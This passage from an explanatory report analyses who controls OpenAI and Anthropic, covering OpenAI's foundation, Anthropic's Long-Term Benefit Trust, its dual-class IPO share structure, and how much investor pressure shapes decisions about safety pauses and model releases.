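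OpenAI had its own reason to restructure, since it needed far more money than investors would supply on the old terms. The deadlines therefore do not prove that investors forced it to restructure against its will. The change in the plan suggests that two state officials had more influence over who controlled OpenAI than investors who could withhold $20 billion.

The foundation now has strong formal powers. Stokel-Walker reports that it can appoint and remove every director of the business, and that its Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But Altman or someone he designates makes the initial decision about whether a model is safe enough to release. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled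 by the potential for profits" when serving on both.

The foundation's new stake gives it less incentive to gamble than its old claim on returns above the cap, because the stake rises and falls with every dollar of OpenAI's value. But it also gives the foundation more to lose from caution. If a long pause cut OpenAI's March 2026 valuation by a tenth, the foundation would lose roughly $20 billion that it might have planned to spend on curing diseases.

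Since the restructuring, most of OpenAI's new money has come from companies with far more money than a venture fund. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of the $122 billion in the March 2026 round, or 90%. Amazon attached further conditions to $35 billion of its $50 billion. Even if venture funds had supplied all the rest, they could have threatened to withhold only about a tenth of the round.

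### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic limited investors' votes instead of their returns. When it closed its Series C round in 2023, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds Class T stock, which carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect directors. At first it could elect one of five directors, with the number later rising to two and then three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

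Venture investors had a formal say of their own while Anthropic was private. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the company just before its listing, explains that holders of voting preferred stock elected one of seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, certain decisions listed in a confidential agreement needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. On a board of five, three votes would have been only 60%, so the company needed either the investors' director or four votes.

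By September 2026, the public charter gave the director much less power. Earlier investors received protection against dilution if the director did not approve certain issues of new shares, such as those for a new employee option plan. A separate agreement between Anthropic and its investors may have given the director other rights, but the company has not published it.

Anthropic then asked its shareholders to approve a structure that gave its seven founders control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The venture funds had a strong financial reason to agree, because the IPO would let them start selling their shares. The table shows what changed.

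| Group | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elects four of seven directors | Elects four of seven directors, with an extra approval rule for one |
| Founders | Vote with other common shareholders, who elect two directors | Hold 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three directors |
| Venture investors | Vote with other preferred shareholders, who elect one director | Share 49.9% of the general vote with all other Class A holders |
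| Amazon and Google | No general vote | No general vote |

Anthropic's new share structure separates voting power from ownership. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google 13.4% (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), but their Class N shares carry no vote on general matters. Dario Amodei owns only about 2% (The Next Web, *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*). The founders' control comes from their special voting share, called Class F.

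### What Anthropic's shareholders may decide

Anthropic told buyers of its Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A fund with 2% of all Anthropic's shares, assuming they are all Class A, would have about 1.5% of the general vote and no vote on the four directors the trust chooses. Even if every venture fund, pension fund and private saver voted the same way, the founders could outvote them.

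If most of the founders cannot agree, however, their share follows the split among Class A votes, so outside investors decide the result. The founders' share also disappears once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's directors would serve staggered three-year terms, so a majority of shareholders could not replace all of their directors in a single year. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that selling more stock would not dilute the founders' 50.1%.

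Investors can also sell their shares or go to court. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake in a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit, the public mission and the interests of people the company affects. A venture fund could therefore ask a judge to enforce the company's duty to the public, which people without shares cannot do. Such a lawsuit would be hard to win because the directors have wide discretion over how to strike the balance.

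Weak voting rights for outside shareholders are common in technology companies and do not prove that a company cares about safety. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American listings in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders can use the same arrangement to take larger risks than their investors would accept. The trust is more unusual because its members cannot profit from the company's growth.

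It is unclear how much the trust can do. It can block major decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). But Popular AI notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions may be right if the trust can block only a few exceptional transactions. The trust is also entitled to advance notice of some actions, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which would give its directors time to object.

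One of the trust's four board seats is less secure than the others. 凤凰网 reports that when the trust chooses a director for that seat, or removes one without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and let employees vote on it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the committee. If employees sided with the founders, the trust could be sure of only three of the seven directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

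That gives Anthropic's employees a role somewhat like the one OpenAI's employees took in 2023. They know more about the company's models than most trustees do, and some may care deeply about safety. But nearly all own valuable shares, so they have far more to lose from a costly pause than the trustees do. Employees vote on only one board seat and have no vote on decisions about particular models. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, found nothing in the prospectus that required executives to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

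### The power to refuse the next round

An investor without votes can still refuse to invest more. This threat was most serious just after Anthropic's founding in 2021, when it had no revenue and many venture firms turned it down. Its revenue was still small in 2023, yet the investors who bought shares that year accepted the trust. The trust's power over the board grew partly as the company raised more money. This arrangement may have been a compromise with early investors, though Anthropic has not described it that way.

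Investors' threat to withhold money is now weak. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private share sale alongside it, according to Zinner. The total is about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026. A venture fund that withheld $1 billion would reduce that total by 0.4%. Sovereign funds such as Singapore's GIC, which don't have a venture fund's ten-year limit, could easily replace that sum.

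Anthropic still depends on outside money and goodwill in the longer run, because its commitments total about $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Its suppliers have more leverage than venture funds do, since they could delay equipment or claim unpaid rent. Some have also promised further money. Google has promised up to $10 billion more under certain conditions, and the chip maker AMD up to $2.5 billion more as Anthropic deploys its chips. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

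AMD's terms could favor speed, because Anthropic gets the money only when it meets milestones for receiving and using chips. If Anthropic wanted to pause, it would have to weigh the loss of that money. But the $2.5 billion is about 1% of what Anthropic already has, so this incentive is small. A chip maker would also want customers to use more chips even if venture capital didn't exist.

### Pressure in both directions

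Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, agreed to a safety check on releases, but part of Microsoft then ignored it. The two companies had set up a joint board to review major releases. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board had approved it, as Microsoft later confirmed to the New York Times.

In March 2026, Reuters reported that some of Anthropic's investors wanted the company to calm its dispute with the US military over limits on the use of Claude. The government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business. Anthropic went to court instead of dropping the limits, and a judge ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. This is evidence that investors will press a company to compromise on a safeguard to avoid a commercial loss, though not that they like risk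 for its own sake. It is also evidence that Anthropic could refuse them.

Anthropic has turned down some revenue without losing its investors. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and chose not to build image and video generators, partly to save computing power for research and safety. The company warned shareholders that its decisions "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan. Investors who bought shares despite the warning may have trusted the founders' judgment or expected such sacrifices to remain small beside the company's growth.

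The best-known investor to argue for slowing AI development is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large financing round in 2021. In March 2023, he signed an open letter asking all AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic paused. Tallinn was investing his own money and had long worried about human extinction, so his example is weak evidence of what a fund manager with a ten-year deadline would do.

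Investors' clearest publicly documented demands concerned their returns, the choice of chief executive and a quarrel with a major customer. There is no similar public record of a venture fund telling OpenAI or Anthropic when to release a model. Investors may give different advice in private, and a company that wants to raise money may do what it expects investors to want without being told.

Investors who wanted both companies to slow down would struggle to make them do so. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as ruling out a slowdown unless the rest of the industry joins in. Many funds own shares in both companies and might support a joint slowdown. But they cannot elect any directors at OpenAI, where the foundation appoints the whole board, and the founders can outvote them at Anthropic.
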